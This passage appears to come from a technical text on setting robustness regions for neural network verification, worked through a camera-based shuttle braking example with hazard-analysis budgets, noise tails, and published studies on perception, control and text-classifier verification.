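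One test network with 27 inputs controls a simulated robot whose nine sensors look in different directions for apples, poison and walls. The bound on total input error for one of its actions was 0.154 at α = 1.1 and 1.273 at α = 1.7. If all 27 inputs are off by the same amount, each may be off by less than 0.006 in the first case and 0.047 in the second. A contract based on this method therefore has to state how confident the network must be (α) as well as how accurate the sensors are.

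The method doesn't scale to networks near the size of the shuttle's. For a highway simulation with 60 inputs and 70 hidden units, computing one bound took 37 minutes with 360 parallel threads. For MNIST, Cheng and colleagues mostly checked single images, and some of those checks timed out after an hour. They also note that such bounds generally don't cover transformations such as scaling or rotation, so a camera that slips on its bracket violates the contract's assumptions even if its noise stays within the assumed bounds.

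The shuttle team can write the contract over the region it already has. Over a stated range of temperatures and light levels, the camera supplier guarantees noise of at most 0.5 grey levels after averaging, an offset within 1 level and an exposure error within 3%. The network team proves that, within these limits, the distance estimate changes by at most 1 m on each test frame. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the network team can retrain, or the two teams can renegotiate. For example, averaging blocks of 6 by 6 pixels instead of 4 by 4 would reduce the noise limit from 2.9 to 1.9, but thin poles would lose contrast and the network would need a smaller input.

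The operator can also check that the contract still holds in service. If the noise in one shuttle's camera rises from 2.0 to 2.6 grey levels as it ages, the noise limit after averaging rises from 2.9 to 3.8. Rounding brings it to 4.3, above the 3.4 in the contract. A technician can detect this from two frames of a blank wall, without access to the network, and replace the camera.

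## From hazard analysis to output tolerance, failure rate and radius

The contract between the shuttle's camera supplier and its network team allows the distance estimate to change by at most 1 m and requires each limit on the camera's error to hold with probability 0.999. Measuring the camera cannot determine either number. Numbers like these usually come from a hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system can cause harm and work out how large and how frequent each component's errors may be. The analysis therefore tends to fix the output tolerance δ and the coverage level, while the radius ε still depends on the camera and the road. A few methods are possible exceptions because they compute a limit on the input backwards from a safety requirement.

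### What the analysis produces

Engineers start from an unsafe event, such as the shuttle hitting an obstacle, and judge its severity, which determines how often they can accept the event. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) gives failure mode and effects analysis, which lists how each part can fail and what would follow, as one way to do this.

The next step is to divide the tolerable rate among the components. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) uses a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the unsafe event and branches into the component failures that could cause it. The probability at the network's branch becomes the network's target, which may take several rounds of retraining to reach.

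A measured error rate isn't enough to show that a network meets its required failure rate. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) recommends using a probabilistic upper bound on the error rate for new data, and adds that the computer running the network can fail too. If the shuttle's network makes no errors on 10,000 independent test frames, its measured error rate is zero, but the test only shows with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.03%.

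The accident rate also has to be connected to the network's errors. *The missing link* (2021), a safety case for perception in automated driving, splits crash risk into three factors: the probability of a given kind of driving situation, of a hazardous misperception in that situation, and of a crash after that misperception. It also requires an argument that the list of hazardous misperceptions is complete.

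All of this concerns the network's outputs. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives example output requirements with numbers: the position of a feature within 5 pixels, a pedestrian within 50 cm, a bounding box at most 10% too large in any dimension. Its robustness examples have no such numbers. They require the network to perform as required in the "defined range of lighting conditions" and to recognise people in any pose. That range still has to be defined, and the guidance suggests listing the ways inputs vary, which requires analysing the road and the sensors.

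The European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, require some information about inputs. The manufacturer has to list every sensed variable with its working range and give installation details critical to performance, such as tolerances on the installation angle. (The European Commission amended the regulation in 2026.) The working range of the shuttle's camera is 0 to 255, which doesn't indicate how noisy the camera is. A tolerance on the mounting angle does bound a disturbance, but that tolerance comes from the bracket and the assembly line.

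### How far the shuttle's estimate may move

The shuttle is travelling at 10 m/s and its brakes slow it at 5 m/s², so it needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m to stop. The software and brakes take 0.2 s to respond, which adds 2 m. If the software brakes as soon as the estimated distance falls to 15 m, 3 m remain for everything that could make the braking late.

The camera records 30 frames a second, but the network reads only every third one. The shuttle therefore travels 1 m between estimates and can pass the 15 m mark by almost that much before the next estimate arrives. A second metre covers the network's error on undisturbed frames, and a third metre covers the change that input disturbances cause, so δ = 1 m. An undisturbed error of 1.5 m, as in the earlier example, exceeds the metre allotted to it, however robust the network is.

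If an estimate is too long by 1 m more than the budget allows, the shuttle brakes 1 m too late and hits the obstacle at √(2 × 5 × 1) = 3.2 m/s, or 11 km/h. If the estimate is too short, the shuttle brakes early and a standing passenger may fall. The team can set different tolerances for the two directions, for example by requiring f(x′) − f(x) to stay between −3 m and 1 m.

The tolerance depends on factors unrelated to the camera, such as road surface and speed. On a wet road, where the shuttle brakes at only 4 m/s², stopping takes 12.5 m plus the 2 m of delay. This leaves only 0.5 m of the 15 m, less than the distance the shuttle travels between estimates. Slowing to 9 m/s reduces the total to 11.9 m and restores the 3 m margin.

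δ can't be turned into ε without a network, either. Suppose the estimate of one network moves by at most 0.1 m for each grey level of disturbance, and that of another by 0.4 m. A tolerance of 1 m allows 10 grey levels for the first and 2.5 for the second, but the camera's noise is the same for both.

Control engineers sometimes choose δ before a network exists. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) replaces a controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step with a network that imitates it. The original controller is designed to stay safe despite an approximation error up to a fixed bound, and the certificate must then show that the network stays within that bound. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) does something similar for errors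 in the estimated state. Its controller keeps a safety function positive with a margin for measurement error, and the size of the margin gives the error the perception system may make. The paper tests this controller on a simulated Segway.

### From an hourly budget to 17 grey levels

Regulation 2022/1426 leaves the acceptance criteria to the manufacturer. In its guidance, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) discusses an example threshold of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, derived from aggregated data on current EU road accidents. The JRC points out that this figure doesn't account for competent and careful drivers, although the regulation requires manufacturers to consider them where data exist.

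Suppose the shuttle team adopts 10⁻⁷ per hour as its budget for excursions, meaning frames in which the noise leaves the specified region. The coverage factor follows in the same way as for the 0.999 box:

1. Ten frames a second make 36,000 frames an hour, so each frame may be an excursion with probability 10⁻⁷/36,000 = 2.8 × 10⁻¹².
2. Dividing this among 150,528 values allows each value to leave its limits with probability 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁷.
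3. A normally distributed value lies more than 8.5 standard deviations from its average with that probability.
4. With noise of 2 grey levels, the radius is 8.5 × 2 = 17 grey levels.

This radius exceeds the label limit of the daylight pole frame, which was at most 15, so no radius satisfies both requirements without averaging. Averaging 4 by 4 pixel blocks reduces the noise to 0.5 levels and its radius to 4.25. Adding 0.5 for rounding and 1 for drift gives a total of 5.75. This exceeds the operational bound of 5 that was defensible at 99.9% coverage, but a specified radius of 6 covers it.

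| Excursions per hour | Probability per frame | Coverage factor | Radius without averaging | Radius with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.4 | 14.7 | 3.7 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.0 | 15.9 | 4.0 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹² | 8.5 | 17.0 | 4.3 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 9.0 | 18.0 | 4.5 |

The hazard analysis therefore affects ε through the coverage level, but only slightly. Making the budget a million times stricter raises the radius by less than a quarter.

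Counting every excursion as a death is also very strict, because a typical excursion puts one value among 150,528 slightly outside its limit and probably doesn't change the network's answer. The three factors of *The missing link* give a more realistic budget. Suppose the shuttle meets one obstacle an hour, and one dangerous misperception in ten leads to a death. The allowed probability of a dangerous misperception is then 10⁻⁶ per obstacle. Only about three frames matter for each obstacle, those between 15 m and 12 m, so the allowed failure probability is 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. This is about 120,000 times looser than 2.8 × 10⁻¹², but the radius only falls from 17 to 14 grey levels.

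A second sensor can relax the camera's budget too. If a radar misses one obstacle in a thousand, independently of the camera, the camera's budget can rise from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴. The JRC accepts this kind of decomposition only if the insufficiencies are to some degree statistically independent and the hazard arises only when all of them occur at once. Heavy rain that affects both sensors would violate the independence assumption. The JRC also warns that simply adding up residual risks can lead to wrong conclusions, because the cases that matter are rare and unusual.

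### The tail beyond the measurements

The radius of 17 grey levels assumes that the camera's noise is still normally distributed at 8.5 standard deviations, where no one has measured it. A full day's recording of a still scene at 30 frames a second contains about 390 billion values, enough to test the distribution out to about 7 standard deviations. Recording a single value beyond 8.5 would take about 380 years. So measurements can support about 14 of the 17 levels, and the last 3 are extrapolation.

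Even an ideal camera departs from the normal model that far out, because the number of electrons in a pixel follows a Poisson distribution, which is slightly lopsided. For the wall, with about 6,000 electrons per pixel, values 8.5 standard deviations above the average occur nearly four times as often as the normal model predicts. Correcting for this changes the radius by only about a third of a grey level.

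Rare faults are a bigger problem. If a transmission error flips the highest bit of an 8-bit value, the value changes by 128 levels, which is more than any sensible radius covers. If such a fault happens once in a million hours, it is ten times more frequent than the budget allows, regardless of photon noise. The software has to detect it, for example with a checksum, or the separate property for defective pixels has to cover it.

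Without an assumption about the shape of the distribution, the calculation gives no useful limit. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a known standard deviation, would require a limit of about 230 million standard deviations. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (2025) takes an intermediate approach and considers the worst distribution in a set. It measures risk by CVaR, the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. The controller in its closed-loop example has two inputs, three hidden units and one output, so it is far smaller than the shuttle's network. The engineer would still have to justify the set of distributions.

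Converting a rate per hour to a probability per frame doesn't require the frames to be independent. The average number of excursions per hour is the number of frames per hour times the probability per frame, even if the frames are strongly dependent. Dependence changes how the excursions cluster. A rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour could mean a single bad frame every 10 million hours or a burst of 100 bad frames every billion hours.

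The burst is much worse for braking. If one frame gives a useless estimate and the next is almost undisturbed, the shuttle brakes 1 m later, which uses up only the metre reserved for disturbances. Two useless frames in a row exceed that metre. If excursions were independent, the team could apply the failure budget to pairs of frames. Solving 36,000 × p² = 10⁻⁷ gives p = 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ per frame, a coverage factor of 6.8, and a radius of 13.6 levels instead of 17. Independence is a fair assumption for photon noise, but not for a smear on the lens, which is still there in the next frame.

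A coverage level means something different for a slowly changing error than for noise. If a camera's offset has a 0.1% chance of lying outside its limit, about one camera in a thousand is outside the limit in every frame, whereas noise with the same coverage exceeds its limit in about one frame in a thousand. In a fleet of 40 shuttles, there is about a 4% chance that at least one operates all day outside its proved region. The limit on the offset should therefore come from testing each camera, not from a probability per frame.

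### Working backwards from a safety limit

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, start from a safety property of a whole system and compute what its perception network has to get right. Their case study is an aircraft steering along a taxiway using camera images. They model the controller and the aircraft's movement as a finite set of states, and first check that the aircraft stays on the taxiway when perception is perfect. Any failure at this stage is a fault in the controller. Then they let perception give any estimate, mark the states in which the aircraft leaves the taxiway, and trace back which estimates lead there. The remaining sequences of estimates are all those that keep the aircraft safe.

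This is a more precise version of δ, since it permits every safe error and depends on where the aircraft is. But it constrains only the network's output. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the camera and the network satisfy the assumption, because the network is complex and the sensor and environment are hard to model. They propose checking the estimates at runtime instead. The monitor can't use the true position then, so it has to be stricter than it would be if the position were available.

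Krish, Mata and colleagues (2024), in *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems*, go all the way to the input. For a network that chooses among a few actions, they find the least sensor noise that can lead the system from a given starting state into an unsafe one. The algorithm works like this:

1. Take the current state and find the action that the network chooses without noise. This action costs nothing.
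2. For every other action, ask a verifier whether any reading within a certain distance of the true one would make the network choose it. Repeat with larger and smaller distances until the smallest noise that causes this action is known to within 0.01% of the sensor's range.
3. Put all these options in a list with their noise. Pick the option with the least noise, simulate one step, and add the options of the new state to the list.
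4. Stop when the system reaches an unsafe state. The answer is the largest noise along the path that led there.

The algorithm can't overestimate the noise needed to reach an unsafe state by more than the search tolerance. If another unsafe path needed less noise at every step, the algorithm would have explored all of it first. Stopping early also gives a valid result, because the system is safe against any noise below the level reached so far.

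A simplified shuttle illustrates the method. Suppose its controller reads the distance directly and brakes whenever the reading is 15 m or less. To cause a collision, noise must keep it from braking until the obstacle is closer than 12 m. If the readings are taken at 15, 14, 13 and 12 m, the noise must exceed 0, 1, 2 and 3 m in turn, so a collision requires noise of just over 3 m. With the worst timing, the last useful reading is taken just under 13 m from the obstacle, and noise of about 2 m is enough. This matches the 2 m left after subtracting the distance between frames from the 3 m budget.

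Krish and colleagues applied the method to four simulated systems, scaling each reading by its range and allowing the same percentage for all of them.

| System | Task | Least noise that leads to a violation |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Avoid a collision with another aircraft | 0.6% (385 ft in distance, 2.3° in angle) |
| Dubins Rejoin | Fly a wingman into formation | 7.2% (up to 72 ft in position) |
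| Cart Pole | Balance a pole on a moving cart | 1.6% |
| Lunar Lander | Land between two markers | 0.1% |

For ACAS Xu they also allowed noise in only some of the readings. The smallest noise that causes a collision is 1.38% when only the direction to the other aircraft is noisy, 2.25% when only that aircraft's heading is noisy, and about 0.85% when both are. Noise of 10% in the distance alone didn't cause a collision. This is a good argument for a box with unequal widths, but it also shows that an engineer can't measure each sensor's tolerance separately and then combine the results.

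These limits are critical radii for a whole run, so they can be used only as requirements on sensor accuracy, even though they resemble radii derived from safety. The system is unsafe if the aircraft's sensors can be wrong by 500 ft, and it has a margin if they are never wrong by more than 100 ft.

Such a demand is only as reliable as the search for attacks behind it. On Cart Pole, two of the published attacks that Krish and colleagues tried needed 13.2% and 14.7% noise to succeed. A third, which trains a second network to choose the disturbances, succeeded at 1.65%. An engineer who relied on the weakest attack would have bought a sensor about nine times too noisy.

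The guarantee holds for one starting state and a limited number of steps, which was 15 for Cart Pole. For ACAS Xu, Krish and colleagues searched over many collision states and ran the simulation backwards, but the search only samples states, and it once returned 0.65% when the true minimum was 0.63%. The method requires a network that chooses from a short list of actions. When they replayed the harmful noise on the original formation-flight network, which has continuous controls, the aircraft came close but didn't collide. The method also needs a simulator that predicts the next state exactly. This is much easier for a controller that reads a few numbers than for the shuttle's 150,528 pixel values, because nobody has an exact simulator of the next frame.

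For camera-based systems, *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) works back from the safety of the whole loop to a range of environmental conditions, such as lighting, in which the loop is safe. It replaces the camera and network with a simpler model that is known to be safe in the loop, then compares that model with the real perception system on data. The comparison is empirical because we don't fully understand how the real system depends on the environment. The operator still has to check whether conditions on the route stay within the range.

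### One frame and the whole drive

Local robustness concerns a single frame, but a collision results from many frames. Krish and colleagues found no case in which noise in a single step caused a violation. For ACAS Xu and the formation flight, most unsafe paths needed noise in over three quarters of the steps.

One-step robustness can therefore be stricter than safety requires. At a distance of 15.01 m, noise of just over a centimetre changes the simplified shuttle's decision not to brake, so the critical radius is almost zero, although the shuttle can tolerate at least 2 m of noise. Reducing the radius wouldn't shrink the noise, so it's better to change the property. The new property could keep the radius at 6 grey levels and require the camera network to estimate at most 15 m in every frame whose obstacle is 13 m away or closer. This allows the network to overestimate the distance by 2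 m at 13 m and by 5 m at 10 m, including any error on the undisturbed frame.

Limiting the error in each distance estimate to δ is not always enough. Suppose the software also calculates the shuttle's approach speed to an obstacle by comparing two estimates made 0.1 s apart. If the first is 1 m too long and the second 1 m too short, both are within δ, but the calculated speed is wrong by 2/0.1 = 20 m/s. The property then has to cover both frames at once. The coverage factor hardly changes when the number of values doubles, so the noise radius is nearly the same, but the verification problem is much larger.

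*Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, by Bellotti, Berta and colleagues, has both problems. They used the verifier Marabou to check a network that parks a simulated car. The network takes 61 lidar distances and some vehicle signals from each of the last five frames, and outputs throttle, brake, steering and gear direction. They chose three scenes with a risk of collision and defined two dangerous combinations of commands for each, such as at least 90% throttle with hard left steering and almost no braking. Marabou proved that the network produces none of the six combinations on the clean readings.

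They then added random noise to the lidar readings, running 1,000 tests at each level. Violations first became more common, reaching 11% of the runs in one test, and then less common as the noise increased further, because the agent increasingly decided to stay still. In the test with 11%, the turning point came at a noise intensity of 0.6 on readings scaled from −1 to 1. A one-step property that requires the same action would count this standstill as a failure, although it may be the safest choice available. (The shuttle has to keep moving at some point, of course, and an agent that stops too often will not be in service for long.)

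The dangerous combinations are also only a rough proxy for safety. A car at 85% throttle with the same steering would pass the check but might still hit the neighbouring car. Bellotti and colleagues set the limits by trial in the simulator, not from a hazard analysis.

Each run in this study adds only one random noise pattern, so the noise levels aren't radii. A proof at one radius covers every smaller radius, but a test at one noise level doesn't cover lower levels. The turning point shows this, since the agent can do better at a high noise level than at a moderate one. A team that tests only at the highest level it expects could miss the worst case, so it should also test a range of lower levels.

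Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, account for uncertainty each time the system chooses an action. Their network estimates each action's future reward. For every reading, the algorithm calculates a lower bound on each estimate over all true states within ε of the reading, and takes the action with the highest lower bound. Because ε is a setting of the controller, its effect on a whole drive is easy to see.

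In a simulation of a vehicle avoiding a pedestrian, a larger ε led to fewer collisions when the position readings were wrong. But the reward fell sharply beyond about 0.2, and at 2.0 the vehicle "runs away" and never reaches its goal. Everett and colleagues attribute this partly to the vehicle entering situations unlike those in its training, where the estimated rewards are unreliable. On a cart-pole task, an attack of size 0.075 cut the average reward from 200 to 105, and an ε of 0.1 restored it to 200. In Pong, where the attack moved the ball by up to 7 pixels, the best ε was about the size of the attack.

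In each of these tasks the best radius followed the size of the disturbance, which supports taking ε from the input. For random noise it was somewhat smaller than the noise limit, since random errors seldom fall at the edge of the region. Everett and colleagues suggest setting ε to 2 standard deviations, taken from the sensor's datasheet, for 95% confidence, and note that covering normally distributed noise completely would need an infinite ε. For a pedestrian's position, with two independent coordinates, 2 standard deviations cover both only 91% of the time. At ten decisions a second, the noise would leave the region nearly once a second. That is far above the shuttle's allowed failure rate but may be acceptable if the rest of the system can tolerate it.

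The disturbance can depend on what the controller does. *VISION-SLS* (2026) calibrates a bound on the perception error for each state and plans a route that accounts for it, for example by passing through a well-lit area where the estimate is better. On a small racing car with a 64-ray lidar, it kept every run safe, compared with a reported 93% for an earlier method. The guarantee holds only if the error bound is valid. For the shuttle, slowing down near the dark end of the route would have a similar effect, since a lower speed allows a larger δ.

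Verifying a complete loop is harder than verifying a single step. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), which studies a taxiing aircraft with a vision network, describes the usual approach of unrolling the loop and analysing many executions of the network together with the physics. Any looseness in the limits calculated for one step carries into the next. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a spacecraft benchmark from the 2026 competition for verification tools in which simulated runs looked stable, but the calculated set of possible states grew until the verifier CORA could prove nothing.

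Four tools took part, with 12 benchmarks. Most of the uncertainty in the benchmarks is in the starting state, and the networks then receive exact readings. In the cruise-control benchmark, for example, the car starts between 79 and 100 m behind another that suddenly brakes, and has to stay at least 10 m plus 1.4 s of travel behind it for the next 5 s. CORA proved this in 3.2 s, but the proof doesn't allow for a distance sensor that is wrong by a metre. To cover that, an engineer has to add the sensor error to the model at every step.

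Tool limitations also influenced the choice of region. CORA verified a cart-pole benchmark only after its developers reduced the starting range of each of the four variables to 40% of its original width, which left 2.6% (0.4⁴) of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues report the reduction openly, but in a safety case the excluded 97.4% would contain starting states that the real cart can have.

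## Setting ranges for lighting, viewpoint, wording and deliberate attack

The shuttle's radius of about 6 grey levels, derived from camera noise and a failure budget, applies to errors that vary from pixel to pixel. But no pixel radius suits weather, a tilted camera or a slightly unfocused lens, because these change many pixel values by a lot while hardly changing the meaning of the scene.

Suppose a white road marking at level 240 lies beside asphalt at level 60. If poor focus replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its two horizontal neighbours, the last pixel of the marking falls from 240 to 180. If the camera turns by about 0.3 degrees, the image shifts by one pixel, and a pixel at the marking's edge changes by 180 levels. A passenger looking at the image would barely notice either change, yet at dusk a change of 4 levels can hide the grey pole completely. An L∞ ball needs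 a radius of 60 to contain the blurred frame, which is four times the label limit of the daylight pole frame.

It is better to set the range on the cause of the change, using a number of grey levels for brightness, a number of degrees for the camera's angle, and a list of permitted rewordings for a sentence.

### From a range to a region

Suppose changing daylight shifts every pixel value in a frame by the same amount b, anywhere from −20 to 20 grey levels. The pole at 120 and the wall at 150 shift together, so the contrast between them stays 30.

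As with the passing cloud, the smallest pixel box containing all these images lets each pixel value vary independently. The pole's value can be anything from 100 to 140 and the wall's anything from 130 to 170, so the contrast between them ranges from −10 to 70. If grey levels are whole numbers, there are 41 shifted images, but the number of images in the box has more than 242,000 digits.

An engineer can shrink the box by cutting the brightness range into pieces and drawing a separate box around each.

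| Pieces | Movement of each pixel within a piece | Contrast between wall and pole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±20 | −10 to 70 |
| 4 | ±5 | 20 to 40 |
| 10 | ±2 | 26 to 34 |
| 40 | ±0.5 | 29 to 31 |

If the verifier proves the property for every piece, it has proved it for the whole range. Some tools, including CORA and PyRAT, can split the inputs automatically. Splitting works well for one parameter, but verification time grows quickly when there are several. With 40 pieces each for brightness, blur and tilt, there are 64,000 boxes per frame, which would take the verifier 74 days at 100 seconds per box.

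For brightness, the extra first layer used for exposure error computes x + b from the single input b, which again avoids the box. The layer can also clip a value v at 255 by computing 255 − max(0, 255 − v), whose only nonlinear operation, max(0, ·), is the one most verifiers handle best. Sensor noise adds one more input per pixel. With b between −20 and 20 and noise of up to 3.4 levels, the contrast stays between 23.2 and 36.8.

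This region is a zonotope, a shape formed by adding up line segments in different directions. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) compared zonotopes with boxes on a text classifier. CORA verified 55.73% of the zonotopes and 29.10% of the boxes, but the stronger verifier α,β-CROWN verified 88.41% of the boxes. α,β-CROWN doesn't accept zonotopes as input regions, but the extra layer gets around this because the verifier only has to handle a box of parameters. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition's specification format could not express linear relations between inputs until version 2.0 added them this year.

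Blur and viewpoint are harder because the image doesn't change in proportion to the parameter. A team can model blur as (1 − t) times the sharp frame plus t times a blurred one, which is linear in t. But an equal mixture of the two frames isn't quite what a half-defocused lens produces, so the team has to compare the mixture with real defocused images. Camera movement is even harder, as the tiny radii in the indoor-camera benchmark show.

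Another option is to put an image generator in front of the classifier, as in the competition's obstacle-distance benchmark. A second benchmark does the same for slanted handwritten digits. Its generator takes a fixed digit and a few numbers that describe the distortion, and the verifier varies only those numbers within a ball. The ball's radius is not in degrees, so before anyone could use the proof in a safety case, they would have to generate images from the edge of the ball and measure how far the digits lean.

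### Measuring the variation in service

The most direct way to set a parameter's range is to measure it where the system will run. For the shuttle, the team could log the brightness of a fixed grey panel at the depot gate, or put a light sensor on the roof.

Measuring the range of lighting takes much longer than measuring noise, because each frame contains only one level of daylight and the next 10,000 frames have nearly the same one. The effective sample size is therefore closer to the number of days recorded than the number of frames.

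Suppose the team logs the darkest and brightest readings on each of 250 days, and all of them lie between −38 and +31 levels relative to the test frame. If tomorrow is like the other days, the chance that its darkest reading is darker than all 250 earlier ones is 1 in 251, and the same holds for its brightest. The chance of leaving the recorded range is therefore at most 2/251, or about 0.8%. Reducing this bound to 0.1% would require 1,999 days, about five and a half years. The bound also assumes that the days are alike, so it may not hold in winter if the 250 days run from February to October.

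No shuttle project can wait that long, so the team would choose a somewhat wider range, say −50 to +40, and have the roof sensor check during the drive that the light stays within it. This is much easier than checking whether noise stays within a region, because it involves only one number, which another instrument can measure. If the light leaves the range, the shuttle slows down or stops.

A range of 90 levels around one frame may be too wide for any network to handle. The team can instead record the same scene at several light levels and set a smaller range around each frame. If the frames are 10 levels apart, a range of ±5 around each one covers the levels in between.

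### Asking how far people still answer correctly

A second method sets the range by how much change people can tolerate rather than how much conditions vary. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that if a change in an image doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the machine's.

They measured this for eight kinds of change. To choose them, they started with a checklist of 1,470 computer vision hazards and kept 954 entries that describe things that can go wrong in an image. They then selected changes that two software libraries could produce at any strength.

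Hu and colleagues recruited about 2,000 people online. Each person saw an image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of noise, and had to say whether the image contained a car. Nobody saw the same picture twice, even in a changed version. For each kind of change, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and changed photographs from ImageNet and collected five answers per image, for a total of 80,000 across all kinds of change. They also ran a smaller experiment on the low-resolution CIFAR-10 images.

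The same strength setting can affect images differently. Brightening makes a car easier to see in a dark photograph but harder to see in an overexposed one. Hu and colleagues therefore scored each change from 0 (no visible loss of quality) to 1, based on existing measures of perceived image quality. They grouped the images by score and looked for the score at which people did significantly worse than on the originals, once for the share of correct answers and once for the share of answers that matched those on the original image.

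| Change | ImageNet, correct answers | ImageNet, same answers | CIFAR-10, correct answers | CIFAR-10, same answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | | |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Random noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | | |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Colour shift | 0.82 | 0.67 | | |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
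| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | | |

(For brightness on ImageNet, the paper's worked example uses 0.8 and 0.86 instead of 0.87, so anyone who wants to reuse that threshold should go back to the published data.)

Most of the thresholds are above 0.6, so people coped with changes that made the images look very bad. The thresholds are stable within a dataset, since two random subsets with 60% of the ImageNet images gave practically the same curves. But they don't carry over between datasets. The threshold for frost is 0.84 for the sharp photographs and 0.61 for the small ones.

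Hu and colleagues then tested 13 image classifiers. None met the requirements with 95% confidence, though some came close. In the noise test, ResNet50's accuracy was 99.53% on the original images and 99.08% on noisy images within the human range. The accuracy of one classifier trained for robustness on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.30% to 95.57% when the brightness changed.

The score is not a physical unit, so to turn such a threshold into a region for a verifier, the engineer has to adjust b in each frame until the score reaches the threshold. That might happen at +70 levels in a daylight frame and at −25 in a dusk frame, so the range differs from frame to frame.

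The thresholds are also averages, marking where people as a group start to do worse, and some individual images become unreadable well before that. Hu and colleagues require only that the classifier's average performance hold up, which they check on random samples. Verification requires the right answer on every image in the region, including those that people got wrong. Turning the threshold directly into a local robustness property therefore demands more of the classifier than people achieved.

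Smaller experiments also tend to give wider ranges, because accuracy has to fall further before a test detects the drop. If people get 95% of the original images right, a standard test at the 5% level detects a drop in a group of 50 answers only when accuracy falls to 88%, but in a group of 500 it detects a drop to about 93%. This is a problem if the range is supposed to exclude images that people can't read.

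Human performance is better evidence for the label limit than for the operational bound. Hu and colleagues drew the strength of each change uniformly, and point out that heavy snow may matter less to a car in the tropics. A shuttle on a tropical campus would waste effort on proving robustness to all the frost that people can see through. If the recorded light on the route varies by 50 levels and people cope with 70, the specified range should be between 50 and 70 levels. If people cope with only 30, the shuttle has the same problem as with the pole at dusk and needs better lights.

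The shuttle team would also need its own experiment, because recognising a car is a different task from judging whether an obstacle is closer than 15 m. This is feasible, since the 5,000 answers for one kind of change took only 1,000 seconds of viewing time in total.

### Enclosing the ways to say something

Text has no unit of change equivalent to an image's grey level. An embedding model converts each sentence into a list of numbers for the classifier, and sentences with similar meanings should get similar lists. The competition's safeNLP benchmark uses 30 numbers per sentence. One of its two classifiers has to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, so that a chatbot can disclose what it is. The other has to recognise medical questions, so that the chatbot can decline to give medical advice.

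Ladner and colleagues reproduce the recipe. For each sentence in the class of interest:

1. Generate variants: typing errors, repeated or missing words, and rephrasings written by a language model.
2. Embed the sentence and all its variants as points in the 30-dimensional space.
3. Draw the smallest box that contains all the points.
4. Ask the verifier to prove that the classifier gives the right class everywhere in the box.

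The variants determine the widths of each box, so choosing the generator takes the place of choosing an ε. The benchmark has 1,080 such boxes and allows 20 seconds for each.

Casadio and colleagues, who include the benchmark's proposers, tested how useful these boxes are. They built boxes from word changes for the questions about machines and from a language model's rephrasings for the medical questions. They then generated 144,500 new variants of the machine questions and 11,209 of the medical questions, and counted how many fell inside any box. For comparison, they also counted how many fell inside L∞ balls of two sizes around the original sentences.

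| Questions and region | Regions proved | New variants inside |
|---|---|---|
| About machines, ball with ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| About machines, ball with ε = 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% |
| About machines, boxes from word changes | 1.80% | 47.67% |
| Medical, ball with ε = 0.005 | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Medical, ball with ε = 0.05 | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Medical, boxes from rephrasings | 50.09% | 28.74% |

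The small ball contains only 10 of the 11,209 new medical variants, although its result in the middle column looks excellent. Casadio and colleagues argue that papers on verifying language models should always report the measure in the last column, and this table supports their argument.

The boxes are better than the balls, but in different ways for the two datasets. For the questions about machines, they have about the same volume as the larger balls and contain more variants. For the medical questions, they have about 200 times the volume and contain only 28 more variants out of 11,209, but the verifier can prove ten times as many boxes as balls. The boxes are still crude, because a sentence and its six word-level variants are seven points, which span at most six dimensions, so all the volume of the 30-dimensional box is space between and around the variants.

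Only 47.67% of the new variants fell inside a box, even though programs of the same kind had produced them. Real users will be less predictable. The figure also includes variants in boxes that the verifier proved nothing about, so the share of variants with a proof is lower. With a more precise verifier and a classifier trained on the boxes, the share of proved boxes rose to 45.12% for the questions about machines and 82.24% for the medical ones.

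A more worrying problem is that variants may not mean the same as the original. Casadio and colleagues asked two people to check 290 of them. Among the language model's rephrasings of questions about machines, one annotator judged that 20% no longer belonged to the class, and the other judged that 24% didn't. In one pair, the original asks whether having feelings would make "you" a computer or a human, and the variant asks the same about "it". Both annotators found the two very similar in meaning, but only the original is about the chatbot. The annotators often disagreed about which variants had changed class, so even the label limit is unclear here.

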